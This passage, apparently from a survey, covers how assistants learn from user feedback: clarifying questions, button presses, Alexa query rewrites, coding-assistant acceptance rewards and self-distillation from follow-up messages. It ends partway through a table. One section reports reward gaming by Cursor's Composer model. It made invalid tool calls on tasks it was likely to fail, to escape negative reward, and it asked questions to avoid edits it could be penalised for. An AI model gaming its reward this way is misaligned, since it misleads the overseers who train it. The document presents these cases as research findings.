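A GPT model does each of these small jobs, but an ordinary program decides their order. The result is a tree of named tasks that a person can read. VAL does not use the language model when it acts. Lawley and MacLellan found that language models that ran the whole process often invented actions, such as washing a knife in a game that has no washing. The paraphrase check guards against smaller errors, such as matching "get an onion" to only moving to the onion.

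Twelve people from university communities, all experienced programmers, taught VAL to make onion soup in a simplified version of the video game Overcooked. VAL started with two actions, moving to something and pressing the space bar. Participants could see a list of the tasks it had learned and could undo any exchange. They also had to approve or correct the language model's decisions. This step replaced the paraphrase check during the study and measured how often each kind of decision was right.

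| Decision | Approved by users |
|---|---|
| Splitting the message into actions | 93% |
| Matching an action to a known one | 82% with GPT-3.5, 97% with GPT-4 |
| Choosing the objects | 88% |
| Choosing which objects become blanks | 81% |

Nine of the twelve participants got VAL through the whole recipe. Two got the soup cooked but not served, and one completed nothing. Software crashes stopped two of the three who didn't finish. Ten participants used the undo button, a median of six times.

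Generalising had the lowest approval rate, 81%, and is also where Rosie's rule of thumb goes wrong. The model sometimes kept an important object fixed, and sometimes left a blank for one that never varies, such as the pot. At that rate, if nobody checked, the model would get all three tasks right in a three-task lesson only about half the time. Today's models would probably do better, but deciding what to generalise is still hard because one example rarely shows what the user would want to vary.

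A readable task tree lets the user find such an error before it does harm. "Lower the desk lamp" and "lower the lamp nearest me" look different on a screen even when the user is at the desk, where both mean the same lamp. The user can reject the wrong one then, rather than discover the error later from the sofa. They can also spot the wrong bin before the robot throws anything away.

But a user who is thinking only of the desk may read "lower the desk lamp" and not notice the mistake. VAL's participants mostly found the display clear and useful, but the study didn't test whether they would notice a wrong meaning in it. Because people found waiting confusing, VAL also carried out each built-in action as soon as it had learned it, which was safe in a game that could be rewound.

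### Describing what the assistant did

Explaining a task takes some knowledge of what the assistant can do. Nguyen, Misra and colleagues (2021), in *Interactive Learning from Activity Description*, ask less of the teacher, who only has to describe what the agent has just done. Suppose the user says "dim the floor lamp", and the assistant dims the desk lamp instead. The user then says "you dimmed the desk lamp". The attempt failed, but the assistant can store it as a correct example of how to carry out "dim the desk lamp".

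In each cycle of the ADEL algorithm, the agent receives a request and tries something, the teacher describes the attempt, and the agent stores the description with the attempt. The agent then adjusts its policy so that it is more likely to take the stored actions when it receives those descriptions as requests.

The difficulty is that a beginner's attempts are so aimless that their descriptions resemble nothing a user would ask for. ADEL therefore draws each attempt from a mixture:

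P(attempt) = λ · P_explore(attempt) + (1 − λ) · P_agent(attempt | request)

P_explore produces sensible behaviour of any kind, such as walks through a building that don't loop or hit walls. P_agent is the agent's current policy. The weight λ falls during training, so the attempts and the descriptions of them move closer to what people request. In a word-editing task, the agent got 88% of validation requests right with an even mixture of the two, 56% with exploration alone and almost none with its own policy alone.

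Nguyen and colleagues compared descriptions with demonstrations, in which the teacher supplies the correct actions, and with rewards at the end of each attempt. One task was to follow directions through photographed buildings. The other was to edit words by writing regular expressions, which are short patterns that specify what text to find and replace.

| Feedback | Buildings: success | Buildings: responses needed | Words: success | Words: responses needed |
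|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstrations | 32.0% | 45,000 | 93.0% | 118,000 |
| Descriptions | 31.9% | 406,000 | 89.0% | 573,000 |
| Reward for success | 20.5% | Not reached | 0% | Not reached |
| Reward for closeness | 11.3% | Not reached | 0% | Not reached |

"Responses needed" is the number of responses it took to reach 30% success in the buildings and 85% on the words. Agents trained on descriptions ended up nearly as successful as those trained on demonstrations, but needed five to nine times as many responses. Agents trained on reward did not reach these success rates even with over a million responses. Teachers who give descriptions, however, don't need to know regular expressions or how to steer the agent.

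No household could supply 400,000 descriptions. But these agents started with no language, and an assistant built on a language model would start far ahead of them. The teachers were also models, trained on people's requests, and when an attempt was nearly right, the agent received a real human request as its description. Real users might give less helpful descriptions.

Descriptions can also teach the wrong meaning. Suppose the agent changes "embolden" to "emboldec" with a pattern that replaces every n with c. A teacher who sees only the two words may say "replace the last letter with c", and the agent then links that phrase to the wrong pattern. Nguyen and colleagues had the agent apply each pattern to several words. If "now" also becomes "cow", the last-letter description no longer fits. At the desk, "you dimmed the lamp by me" has the same weakness, because the assistant may have dimmed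 it for another reason.

### When a question is worth the interruption

An assistant with two plausible meanings can also just ask. Tim Paek and Eric Horvitz proposed in 2000 that a system should choose between acting and asking by comparing their expected value. Khebour and Krishnaswamy (2026), in *When to Ask, When to Answer*, use simple prices for this: 1 point for a right answer, −1 for a wrong one, and 0.1 off for each question. If the favourite meaning has probability p and the user's reply would settle the matter, then

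value of acting = p − (1 − p) = 2p − 1

value of asking = 1 − 0.1 = 0.9

Asking is better whenever p is below 0.95. Suppose the user says "dim" from the sofa and the assistant gives "desk lamp" a probability of 0.8. Acting is worth 0.6, so the assistant should ask. At the desk, both meanings call for the same lamp, so acting is worth 1 and a question would waste the user's time. If the user hated interruptions and a question reduced the reward by 0.5, acting would be better on the sofa too, by 0.6 to 0.5, counting only that evening. But an answer that the assistant stores would gain 0.4 on each sofa evening when it would otherwise be as unsure. By the second such evening, the total gain of 0.8 would exceed the 0.5 lost by asking.

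The calculation uses the assistant's own confidence, which can be too high when a meaning has become entrenched. Suppose the gradient learner starts at 0.8 with a step size of 1. If it picks "desk lamp" eight times in a row while the user is at the desk, and is praised each time, its confidence passes 0.95. It then stops asking when the user is on the sofa, and lowers the wrong lamp. A Bayesian learner would still be at 0.8 after the same praise, and would ask.

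An assistant can also learn to ask without being programmed to. Woodward, Finn and Hausman (2019), in *Learning to Interactively Learn and Assist*, trained two simulated agents together to collect objects. The assistant knew which objects to collect only half the time, while its partner always knew but lost points for each move. The assistant learned to step into its partner's view when it was unsure, and the partner learned to move closer to an object only if it was worth collecting. In a separate version with human partners, ten people scored higher with the assistant than alone, though it went after the wrong kind of object in 12% of games.

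### A robot that asks about each part of a command

*Jointly Improving Parsing and Perception for Natural Language Commands through Human-Robot Dialog* (Thomason, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2020) describes an office robot that keeps separate probabilities for a command's action, object, recipient, starting place and destination. The robot asks about whichever part it is least sure of. It may ask an open question, such as "Where should I go?", at most twice for each part, and may not ask the user to confirm two guesses about the same part in a row. When it has no permitted questions left, it shows pictures for the user to scroll through. It acts only after the user has confirmed every part, however confident it is.

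The robot also learns from the user's answers. If the user said "the lab in the middle" and later confirmed a particular room, the robot pairs the phrase with that room. It still has to work out what the words mean, because several readings may fit. If the user confirms an object after saying "the heavy mug", the readings "the heavy thing", "the mug" and "the heavy mug" may all pick out that object. The robot chooses the reading that its parser rates as likely and that identifies the object most clearly, which here is "the heavy mug". It also asks up to three questions about nearby objects, such as whether the user would call one of them yellow.

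Thomason and colleagues trained the robot's software on conversations with online workers and tested it on new ones. The table gives the average number of clarification questions in successful conversations.

| Task | Before training | Object words trained | Object words and parser trained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Go to a room | 7.8 | 7.5 | 7.6 |
| Deliver an object | 13.3 | 11.0 | 10.9 |
| Move an object between rooms | 16.5 | 14.1 | 16.3 |

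Learning words for objects helped with both tasks that involved objects. Also training the parser undid this gain on the longest task, because it made the robot worse at identifying the object. Users felt slightly better understood and less frustrated by the fully trained version, but neither difference was statistically significant. The robot still asked eleven questions for one delivery, which is a lot.

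### Training language models to ask

Language models tend to do the opposite and guess when they should ask. *Let Me Clarify* (2026) notes that clarifying questions remain rare in practice, although several methods exist for training models to ask them. Khebour and Krishnaswamy tested a small open model, Qwen2.5-7B, on shopping conversations with requests such as "What size is that jacket?" in a room full of jackets. Without training or instructions to clarify, it asked a question in 52% of the cases that needed none and asked nothing in 74% of the ambiguous ones. Most of its questions were offers of further help, such as adding an item to the cart. It scored 0.49 points per case, less than the 0.58 it would have scored by never asking.

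Training it to imitate an ideal questioner raised this to 0.94. Reinforcement learning with GRPO then made it worse at cases that needed several questions. GRPO gives a whole conversation one score, so useful and redundant questions get the same credit. Khebour and Krishnaswamy did better by freezing the model and training only a small component that chooses between its proposed question and its proposed answer. The component matched the imitation result and nearly always followed the rule of asking while more than one candidate remained. That rule was easy to learn because the prompt listed the candidates and a simulated user answered every question exactly. A home assistant would have to come up with the candidates itself.

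Li, Wu and Meng (2026), in *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?*, reward a good question as well as the decision to ask. Their method, CIGAsk, measures how much the user's reply helps a frozen copy of the model:

gain = ln P(right answer | with the reply) − ln P(right answer | without it)

If the reply raises the probability of the right answer from 0.2 to 0.8, the gain is about 1.4, and the model earns 0.3 times that. It also earns 0.3 for asking about an ambiguous query, and loses 0.3 for not asking about one or for asking about a clear one. The table shows results for Qwen2.5-7B on questions about financial tables, with another language model acting as the user. The score measures how much the answer's words overlap with those of the right answer.

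| Method | Asks when ambiguous | Asks when clear | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers at once | 0% | 0% | 0.312 |
| Always asks first | 100% | 100% | 0.177 |
| Prompt that lets it choose | 33% | 41% | 0.481 |
| Fine-tuning alone | 0% | 0% | 0.581 |
| CIGAsk | 87% | 26% | 0.795 |

Prompting alone produced a model that asked questions more often when the query was clear. *SpeakRL* (2025), which trained models on 25,000 synthetic conversations, also reports that they completed more tasks and had shorter dialogues, so asking questions need not lengthen an exchange overall.

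### The burden on the user

People may tire of all these questions. Only about 16% of the queries in the financial benchmark are ambiguous, so in a hundred queries CIGAsk would ask roughly 14 needed questions and 22 unneeded ones. Many of VAL's users called its confirmations tedious, partly because it repeatedly asked them to approve "press space".

Some of this is avoidable. VAL could remember earlier approvals, and Lawley and MacLellan estimate that its paraphrase check could replace about four-fifths of the confirmations for matched actions with hardly any more errors. They also suggest confirming more strictly early in a lesson, when a mistake would spoil everything built on it, and relying on the undo button later. *Reasoning about Intent for Ambiguous Requests* (2025) trains a model to give each interpretation with its answer in a single reply, so it doesn't need to ask which one the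 user meant. This suits requests for information better than commands, since an assistant told to dim the lamps can't usefully carry out two interpretations at once.

No fixed penalty for asking a question will suit every user. *Let Me Clarify* points out that what is ambiguous to one user may be perfectly clear to another, and the penalty of 0.1 is a designer's choice rather than a measure of how much questions annoy people. The harm from a mistake varies even more. A user can turn a lamp back up in a second, so guessing does little harm. If a robot told to "discard that" might be throwing away a passport, the penalty for a wrong guess could be 9 points instead of 1. Acting with 98% confidence then has an expected score of 0.98 − 0.02 × 9 = 0.80, compared with 0.90 for asking.

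## Learning from buttons and behaviour in everyday use

Pressing a button takes less effort than explaining a task or answering a question. In *Continual Learning for Instruction Following from Realtime Feedback*, Suhr and Artzi (2022) tested how much an agent can learn from button presses while people use it. In their game, CerealBar, two players walk around a 3D landscape collecting sets of three cards that differ in colour, shape and number. A person leads by typing commands, and the agent carries them out by moving forward or back, turning and stopping. The leader can press a positive or negative button at any time. A third button cancels the command and counts as a negative signal.

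The agent started with a vocabulary learned from 8,790 commands given in games between people, and it carried out two-thirds of commands correctly in its first round.

### Matching a signal to an action

People press a button slightly after the thing they are reacting to. The system therefore moves each press back by 0.2 seconds and assigns it to the action under way at that moment:

r_i = sgn Σ { f_j : w_i < v_j − 0.2 ≤ w_{i+1} }

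Here f_j is +1 for a positive press and −1 for a negative one, v_j is the time of the press, and w_i is the time action i began. Only the sign of the sum counts, so three positive presses give the same reward as one. An action gets no reward if nobody pressed a button or if the presses cancelled out. Suppose the agent starts turning left at 4.0 seconds and steps forward at 5.0. A negative press at 5.1 seconds is shifted back to 4.9, so it counts against the turn.

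This rule gave a reward to 63.1% of actions. A leader often can't tell that a turn was wrong until the agent has walked several steps in that direction, so the system also spreads rewards backwards. An action without a reward takes the reward of the next action that has one, if that comes within eight actions. This raised the share of actions with a reward to 82.2%. When Suhr and Artzi checked a sample of 100 commands by hand, about 7% of the rewards were wrong, and spreading had not increased that share.

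Some of this accuracy comes from filters the researchers wrote after looking at common mistakes in the feedback. For example, a negative signal for stopping is not applied to the steps before it. If the leader punishes the agent for selecting a card, training leaves out the actions that followed. A household assistant would need its own filters.

The agent then learns by the REINFORCE rule, with each update multiplied by a factor c:

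c = min(1, π_now / π_then)

π_then is the probability the agent gave the action when it took it, and π_now is the probability it gives the action during retraining. Like TAMER, the agent considers only the reward for each action and ignores any it might earn later.

The factor c keeps punishment from making training unstable. Without it, the push against an action would grow without limit as the action's probability approached zero. If the probability has fallen from 0.5 to 0.05, c cuts the push to a tenth. The cap at 1 prevents rewarded actions from gaining extra weight once they have become more likely. But c also shrinks the push towards a rewarded action that the policy now rarely chooses, so it doesn't help a correct but improbable interpretation become more likely.

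### Eleven rounds of play

Over 11 rounds, paid players led 3,368 games and typed 46,573 commands. After each round, Suhr and Artzi retrained the agent from scratch on all the data so far. Other workers judged a sample of 800 commands per round. Accuracy rose from 66.7% to 82.1% and began to level off after the sixth round. The share of actions that drew negative feedback fell from 10.1% to 4.7%.

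Players were also learning what the agent could do. To separate the two effects, Suhr and Artzi reran the first agent alongside the last one, assigning players at random without telling them which agent they had. The unchanged first agent now scored 70.4%, up from 66.7%, and the last one scored 83.6%. Adaptation by the players therefore explains 3.7 points of the 16.9-point improvement, or about a fifth.

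A second experiment compared several versions over five rounds. Without negative signals, accuracy in the fourth round was 76.8%, compared with 81.0% for the full method. Spreading rewards backwards mattered less, giving a lead of about two points in the third round, but the simpler version soon caught up. An agent that started with about a quarter of the human games improved from 34.8% to 64.2%, though players rated only 2% of its first-round games positively. Training on the button presses worked about as well as training on the same number of extra games between people.

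These players had unusual reasons to give feedback. They knew the agent would learn from it, and they had to give it on more than 75% of their commands to qualify for higher pay.

### When users stop saying what fails

As the rounds went on, the share of players' commands that mentioned a landmark such as a tree or a pond fell from 17.9% to 13.5%, and the share that named several cards fell from 6.5% to 3.7%. Suhr and Artzi suggest that players avoided naming several cards because one error could lead to others that they would then have to correct.

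This kind of adaptation helps the game go smoothly but removes evidence the agent could learn from. If the agent has a wrong meaning for "pond" and players stop mentioning ponds, no button press can correct it. Similarly, a user who finds that "dim" fails from the sofa may start turning down the floor lamp by hand and say "dim" only at the desk. Interpreting "dim" as "lower the desk lamp" used to succeed on nine evenings out of ten, and now it succeeds every time the user says the word. The assistant's measured accuracy rises from 90% to 100% although it has learned nothing, and reward no longer slightly favours "lower the lamp nearest me".

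Running the old and new agents side by side would not reveal this, because both would receive the adapted commands. Researchers also need to test the agent on commands from people who have not adapted to it. Suhr and Artzi did so with commands from games between people. The agent's score rose from 39.7 to a best of 46.4 on a strict measure that also penalises stopping in the wrong place. The agent had therefore learned something that carried over to other people's language, although an average could hide a few words it had learned wrongly.

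### Learning from rephrased requests

Few users of everyday products press feedback buttons. *Your Mouse and Eyes Secretly Leak Your Preference* (Chang, Gomez and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that 1% to 3% of users give a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. Companies have therefore looked for feedback in actions users take for other reasons.

One such signal is a second attempt at a failed request. *A Self-Learning Framework for Large-Scale Conversational AI Systems*, by Liu, Guo and colleagues, gives the example of a user who asks for "Fearless" and gets the Pink Floyd song. The user says "stop", repeats the request, gets the same song, and finally asks for "Fearless by Taylor Swift". The last request corrects the first, although the user was only trying to hear the right song.

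Ponnusamy, Ghias and colleagues (2019), in *Feedback-Based Self-Learning in Large-Scale Conversational AI Agents*, describe how Amazon's Alexa learned from such attempts. The system collected three months of anonymised requests from millions of customers and grouped a customer's requests into a session if no more than 45 seconds separated each from the next. It then estimated how often one request led to another, and how often each ended in success or failure. For an original request s and a possible replacement t, it calculated

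score(t) = P(success | t) · Σ Pⁿ(t | s)

where Pⁿ(t | s) is the probability of reaching t from s in exactly n steps. Suppose the speech recogniser hears "play maj and dragons", which always fails. If 60% of customers go on to say "play imagine dragons", and that succeeds 90% of the time, the replacement scores 0.54 and the original scores 0. Alexa then silently replaces the first request with the second for everyone, so one customer's second attempt can spare another customer the trouble.

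People checked 5,679 of these rewrites and judged 93.4% accurate. In a live trial of over two weeks, rewriting reduced failed requests by more than 30%. Alexa learned what some commands meant from these rewrites. For instance, it learned to treat "don't ever play that song again" as "thumbs down this song", which it already understood.

Other rewrites were wrong because users sometimes asked for something else after a request failed, instead of rephrasing it. The system learned to replace "play carter five by lil wayne" with a request for *Carter Four*, an earlier album. Ponnusamy and colleagues explain that if a request fails for a while, people may give up on it and ask for something similar. The system also turned "play swaggy playlist" into "shuffle my songs", because customers had tried many alternatives and ended up with a more general request.

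### When giving up looks like success

The Alexa system labels a session a failure if the customer interrupts, or if Alexa cannot carry out the request and the customer gives up. Otherwise it labels the session a success. If a customer hears the wrong song and leaves the room without interrupting, the session therefore counts as a success.

This can stop the system from learning. Suppose Alexa plays the wrong song for 80 out of 100 customers. If all 80 ask again with the artist's name and get what they want, the original request has a success rate of 0.2 and the replacement scores 0.8, so Alexa adopts the replacement. But if only 20 ask again and the other 60 give up silently, the original appears to have a success rate of 0.8 and the replacement scores only 0.2, so Alexa keeps playing the wrong song. The same would happen with "dim" if the system dimmed the desk lamp and the user on the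 sofa got up to turn down the floor lamp without correcting it.

Liu and colleagues describe a stricter sign of satisfaction, in which the user listens to an album for a long time without interrupting. This excludes people who stop the music quickly, but not those who have left it playing in an empty room.

### Rewrites that distort later feedback

Once Alexa starts rewriting requests, customers respond to the rewrites instead of their own words. *Self-Aware Feedback-Based Self-Learning in Large-Scale Conversational AI* (Ponnusamy, Mathialagan and colleagues, 2022) describes two errors this causes.

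In the first, the speech recogniser often mishears "play team" as "play theme". Alexa learns to rewrite "play theme" as "play team by lorde", and customers stop complaining. If the training data leave out the rewrite, "play theme" looks successful on its own, so Alexa drops the rewrite. The complaints return, Alexa learns the rewrite again, and the cycle repeats.

In the second, the training data always include the rewrite as though the customer had said it. For example, "play la da dee" works well until Alexa wrongly changes it to "play lady". Complaints about the change then count against the original request, so it looks as if it always needed rewriting.

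The 2022 system instead compares how well a request does with and without a given rewrite. It uses the customer's own history if there is enough of it, and all customers' history otherwise. It also gives a rewrite less credit if the customer's next request sounds similar, since that suggests the customer is trying again. In trials lasting nearly six weeks, customers had between 23% and 31% fewer failed requests than with the earlier system, depending on the language.

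A popular rewrite that suddenly becomes wrong is still hard to remove, because its meaning is entrenched across many users and Alexa may need about as much negative feedback as the rewrite had received positive feedback. If a rewrite succeeded 9,000 times in 10,000 and then began to fail every time, it would take another 8,000 failures to bring its overall success rate down to 50%. Ponnusamy and colleagues suggest giving recent feedback more weight, and meanwhile rely on separate checks that update more often.

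### Accepted and rejected suggestions

Coding assistants get a clearer signal, because a programmer either accepts a suggested edit or doesn't. In September 2025, Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, described how the company Cursor trains its Tab model on these choices. In a simplified version of the reward, the model earns 0.75 if the user accepts a suggestion, −0.25 if the user rejects it, and 0 if it suggests nothing. If the user would accept with probability p, the expected reward for making a suggestion is

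0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

so the model should make one only when p is above 25%. The training method needs data from the current model, so Cursor kept releasing updated versions, each of which took 1.5 to 2 hours to release and collect data from.

The new model made 21% fewer suggestions, and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate. For the same amount of use, the number of accepted suggestions therefore hardly changed (0.79 × 1.28 = 1.01). Most of the improvement came from showing fewer unwanted suggestions, which helps programmers who dislike interruptions but isn't evidence that the model understood more of what programmers wanted.

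Acceptance is also a poor measure of how useful a suggestion is. GitHub originally optimised its Copilot assistant for acceptance rate. In October 2025, GitHub's *The road to better completions* reported that this could favour many short, simple suggestions. GitHub now also counts how much accepted text stays in the code. An early attempt at reinforcement learning instead produced long suggestions full of unnecessary comments.

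Cursor later applied the approach to Composer, a model that carries out longer programming tasks. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, March 2026) describes the system, which learns from signals such as whether edits remain in the code and whether users send a dissatisfied follow-up message. It can produce a new version of Composer about every five hours. In a live comparison, 2.28% more edits remained and users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied messages.

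Composer also learned to avoid negative rewards. It uses tools to read files and run programs, and Cursor had discarded examples with invalid tool calls from the training data. Composer began making invalid calls on tasks it was likely to fail, because those attempts then earned no negative reward. Cursor fixed this by counting invalid calls as failures.

Composer also learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, because it wasn't penalised for code it hadn't written. Cursor noticed that the model was editing less and changed the reward. The questions looked careful, but an assistant that avoids edits this way loses the chance to find out whether its interpretation was right.

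### What it means when nobody copies an answer

Even when users accept a suggestion with a clear action, the absence of that action doesn't always mean they rejected it. RLinf's *A First Look at the “Last Mile” of Agent Deployment* describes an open-source version of Cursor's method that records a rejection if the user has not pressed Tab within 10 seconds. If a programmer spends 11 seconds reading a good suggestion, the system records a rejection and the model is trained to treat the suggestion as bad.

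The problem is worse with chat programs, where a user may copy a good answer but has no particular way to reject a bad one. *Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) introduces a correction called ImplicitRM. It assumes that a user copies an answer only if they like it and are in a situation where they would copy an answer they liked. The answers nobody copied then fall into three groups: those a user disliked but would have copied if they had liked them, those a user liked but had no reason to copy, and those a user disliked and would not have copied even if they had liked them.

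If a user likes an answer with probability p and would act on liking it with probability t, then

P(liked | not copied) = p(1 − t) / (1 − p·t)

Suppose users like 70% of an assistant's answers, both to factual questions and in casual conversation. They copy 80% of the factual answers they like but only 10% of the conversational ones, and they never copy answers they dislike. The chance that a user liked an uncopied answer is then 32% if it was factual and 68% if it was conversational. Treating every uncopied answer as a failure would teach the model that people dislike its conversation.

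ImplicitRM trains one estimator for p and another for t. It alternates between using them to estimate which group each uncopied answer belongs to and retraining them on those estimates. Wang and colleagues tested it on three collections of answers with known ratings, hiding most of the ratings to imitate users who rarely copy anything. The table shows how much of the variation in the true ratings each method explained, where 1 is perfect.

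| Method | HelpSteer | UltraFeedback | PKU-SafeRLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treats uncopied answers as bad | 0.12 | 0.15 | 0.55 |
| Best earlier method | 0.28 | 0.48 | 0.75 |
| ImplicitRM | 0.31 | 0.52 | 0.79 |

Most of the improvement comes from not treating every uncopied answer as bad, a mistake that several earlier methods also avoid. The correction helps most when users rarely act. On UltraFeedback, the corrected method beat the simplest one by about 0.65 when users acted on 10% of the answers they liked, but by only 0.10 when they acted on 90%.

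The proof that ImplicitRM is unbiased assumes that the method has estimated the groups correctly, which copying data alone can't guarantee. If users copy 8% of a certain kind of answer, they may like 80% of those answers and copy 10% of the ones they like, or they may like 10% and copy 80% of those. Both explanations predict the same data, just as both meanings of "dim" predict the same praise at the desk. Telling them apart requires other evidence, such as a few direct ratings. The tests also used simulated copying, and the method assumes that every copy means approval, which is wrong when a user copies a bad answer to show a colleague how bad it is.

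### Mouse movements and gaze

A user who neither rates nor copies an answer still has to read it. Chang and colleagues recorded the mouse movements of 59 online workers and used their webcams to estimate where they looked. The workers chose unfamiliar topics and asked language models about them, often comparing two answers side by side. The researchers then trained a program to predict which answer each worker preferred, using features such as how long the worker spent on each answer and how far down they read.

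Predictions from the text alone were right about 55% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. Adding mouse and gaze data raised this to 64%. Mouse data mattered more, since accuracy fell to 61% without it and to 63% without gaze data. One reason is that people have to move the mouse to scroll through a long answer. For short answers, the program relied more on gaze.

The 64% accuracy is probably a little too high, because Chang and colleagues chose the 50 most useful features using all the data, including the examples they later tested on. With all features, accuracy was 61%, a smaller gain over text alone.

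They also used the predictions to train eight small language models and had another model score the answers out of 10. Training on text-based predictions raised the average score by 0.12 points, and training on predictions that included mouse data but not gaze raised it by 0.35. When the predictions included both mouse and gaze data, the gain was only 0.19, possibly because the gaze data were noisy.

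The method works only on answers that somebody has already read, so each new round of training needs new recordings. People read in very different ways, and page layout affects where they look. Someone may linger on an answer because it is either interesting or confusing. Chang and colleagues warn that their results could encourage companies to track mouse and eye movements without consent. Users who knew about the tracking might change how they read, as CerealBar's players changed how they wrote.

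## Language-model assistants that learn from follow-up messages

People who dislike a chat program's answer rarely press a feedback button, but they often send another message. *From Retrieval to Synthesis* (2026) quotes messages students sent after ChatGPT misread a request, such as "no i mean without using boolean" and "no i mean about me. I am in college studying computer science."

SHRDLURN had to learn from scratch what "red" meant, but an assistant built on a language model has already learned the words in these messages. It mostly has to learn what the user leaves out of a short request and expects it to fill in, such as which lamp to dim.

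### What users write next

In *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025) studied two public collections of conversations. In LMSYS-Chat-1M, people were mostly comparing language models, while in WildChat they used GPT models for everyday tasks. The researchers labelled every user message after the first in 109 conversations. In the longer conversations, more than half of these messages contained feedback. Most of it was negative: users rephrased the request, said the answer was wrong, explained how to fix it, or asked for something missing.

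Praise was rare, and in LMSYS-Chat-1M some users praised models for complying with harmful requests. Training a model to repeat whatever users praise could therefore make it less safe.

Feedback is also hard to find automatically. GPT-4o-mini identified only 36% of the messages that contained feedback, and 61% of the messages it flagged contained any.

### Scoring an answer in hindsight

Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions*, avoid this detection step. They observe that a model can often improve its answer once it has seen the user's complaint. Their method, self-distillation policy optimization (SDPO), trains the model to give the improved answer before the complaint arrives. Distillation means training one model to match another's probabilities. Here both are the same model, but only the one being matched sees the follow-up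 message.

1. The model answers a request. It builds the answer from tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives each one a probability.
2. The user sends a follow-up message.
3. The system adds that message to the original prompt, labelled as a future message from the user, and has the model score its old answer again. The model doesn't write a new answer.
4. The system compares the two probabilities of each token.
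5. Training strengthens the tokens that the follow-up made more probable and weakens those it made less probable.

For token yᵢ, request x and follow-up o, the learning signal is

Aᵢ = ln π(yᵢ | x, o, earlier tokens) − ln π(yᵢ | x, earlier tokens)

This difference replaces the reward in the REINFORCE rule. Each token gets its own value, whereas a reward would be a single value for the whole answer.

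In the paper's example, a user asks whether water is wet and requests a YES or NO answer. The model replies, "YES, water is wet." The user then writes, "I said YES or NO only." The probabilities below are invented to show the calculation.

| Token | Probability without the follow-up | Probability with it | Signal |
|---|---|---|---|
| YES | 0.70 | 0.80 | +0.13 |
| , | 0.60 | 0.03 | −3.00 |
| water | 0.50 | 0.40 | −0.22 |

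A single punishment for the whole answer would have made "YES" less likely too, although the user didn't object to it. SDPO mainly lowers the probability of the comma, where the model continued instead of stopping. The signal for "water" is small because each token is scored given the tokens before it, and some explanation is likely after "YES," with or without the follow-up message. The old answer contains no example of stopping after "YES", but making the comma less likely leaves more probability for stopping there.

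### Results on real and simulated users

Kleine Buening and colleagues trained four models on 14,000 WildChat conversations from a subset that other researchers had filtered for signs of feedback. The conversations yielded about 50,000 answers with follow-up messages. GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 had written the answers, so the four models learned from users' follow-ups to other models.

The table gives scores before and after training. AlpacaEval measures how often a judge model prefers the model's answers to those of a reference model, IFEval tests instruction following, and the Arena-Hard column covers difficult mathematics and coding.

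| Model | AlpacaEval 2.0 | IFEval | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 37.9 → 46.1 | 81.9 → 83.2 | 9.0 → 7.8 |
| Qwen3-8B | 49.3 → 51.9 | 83.9 → 85.0 | 14.0 → 15.5 |
| Olmo3-7B-SFT | 34.3 → 35.2 | 80.2 → 80.6 | 2.4 → 2.4 |
| Olmo3-7B-DPO | 50.4 → 51.8 | 80.2 → 80.4 | 1.7 → 2.0 |

Most of the gains are small. The largest gain, for Qwen3-4B on AlpacaEval, came with lower scores on mathematics and coding. With randomly chosen WildChat conversations instead of the filtered ones, Qwen3-8B gained 1.4 points on AlpacaEval and lost 0.6 on Arena-Hard.

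Besides the untrained models, the only baseline on real conversations was a version of Qwen3-4B trained to imitate the logged answers. Its AlpacaEval score fell to 18.9, which rules out imitation as the source of the gains. It is a weak baseline, though, because older models had written many of those answers.

The effect was much larger with a single simulated user who always wanted the same thing. When the user preferred short, casual, beginner-friendly summaries, the trained Qwen3-4B beat its original version in over 85% of comparisons after 50 interactions and over 95% after 200. However, Qwen3-8B both simulated the user and judged the summaries, so these figures may overstate how well the method works.

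### When the model misreads the correction

The same study did not measure what happens when the model misunderstands a follow-up message. Its theory assumes the problem away. Suppose users tend to send the messages that best fit their wishes, and the model revises its probabilities as a Bayesian would. Then, averaged over the user's possible messages, the signal for a whole answer y equals

r(x, y) − ln Z(x, y)

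where r is how much the user likes the answer and Z is a normalising term. A model that misreads the message breaks the second assumption.

Because the model supplies its own training signal, it is likely to learn from any correction it misreads, and nothing outside the model checks for the error. Suppose the user on the sofa says "dim", the assistant replies "Lowering the desk lamp", and the user writes "no, the floor lamp". Every sensible reading of the correction makes "desk" less probable. But if the model interprets it to mean that "dim" always refers to the floor lamp, training shifts probability towards that meaning, and the assistant may lower the wrong lamp when the user is back at the desk. The risk is greater if the prompt never mentioned the sofa, because the model then can't link the correction to where the user was sitting.

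The experiments offer only indirect evidence about this risk. When a user followed a request for an email with "What is 27*4?", the signals were close to zero, so the irrelevant message had little effect on the model. But a misread correction is relevant, and could produce large signals in the wrong direction. Kleine Buening and colleagues suggest that SDPO works best when the model can reliably interpret follow-ups. That might explain Qwen3-4B's loss on Arena-Hard, but they did not test this.

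A model can unlearn a wrong lesson. When the simulated user's preferences flipped after 250 interactions, Qwen3-4B quickly reversed what it had learned. But the simulated user kept giving clear feedback, while a real user might stop using the command.

### Different updates for different parts of a message

A follow-up message can also contain several lessons that apply more or less widely. Li, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Different Feedback, Different Updates*, illustrate this with a message that corrects a fact, sets a length limit, asks for a kitchen analogy and requests an unrelated poem. Their system, SLIFT, uses the model to split such a message into parts and gives each part one of three labels:

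- **Fix:** every fully valid answer to the original request must satisfy it, as with the factual correction and the length limit.
- **Spec:** it narrows the choice among answers that are already valid, as with the kitchen analogy.
- **Null:** it gives no reliable lesson about the original request, as with the poem.

"I said YES or NO only" would be a Fix, because the original request already required it.

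SLIFT then trains two small add-ons to the model. The first learns the Fixes by a version of SDPO, with a penalty for drifting from the model's original behaviour. The second learns from the Specs. Given the request and the first add-on's answer, it either keeps the answer or outputs what to change. SLIFT does not train towards the Null parts.

Li and colleagues tested this on MemoryBench, where another language model plays the user. The table gives average scores on new requests.

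| Method | Qwen3-8B | Ministral3-14B |
|---|---|---|
| No learning | 49.2 | 49.8 |
| SDPO on the whole message | 49.6 | 48.7 |
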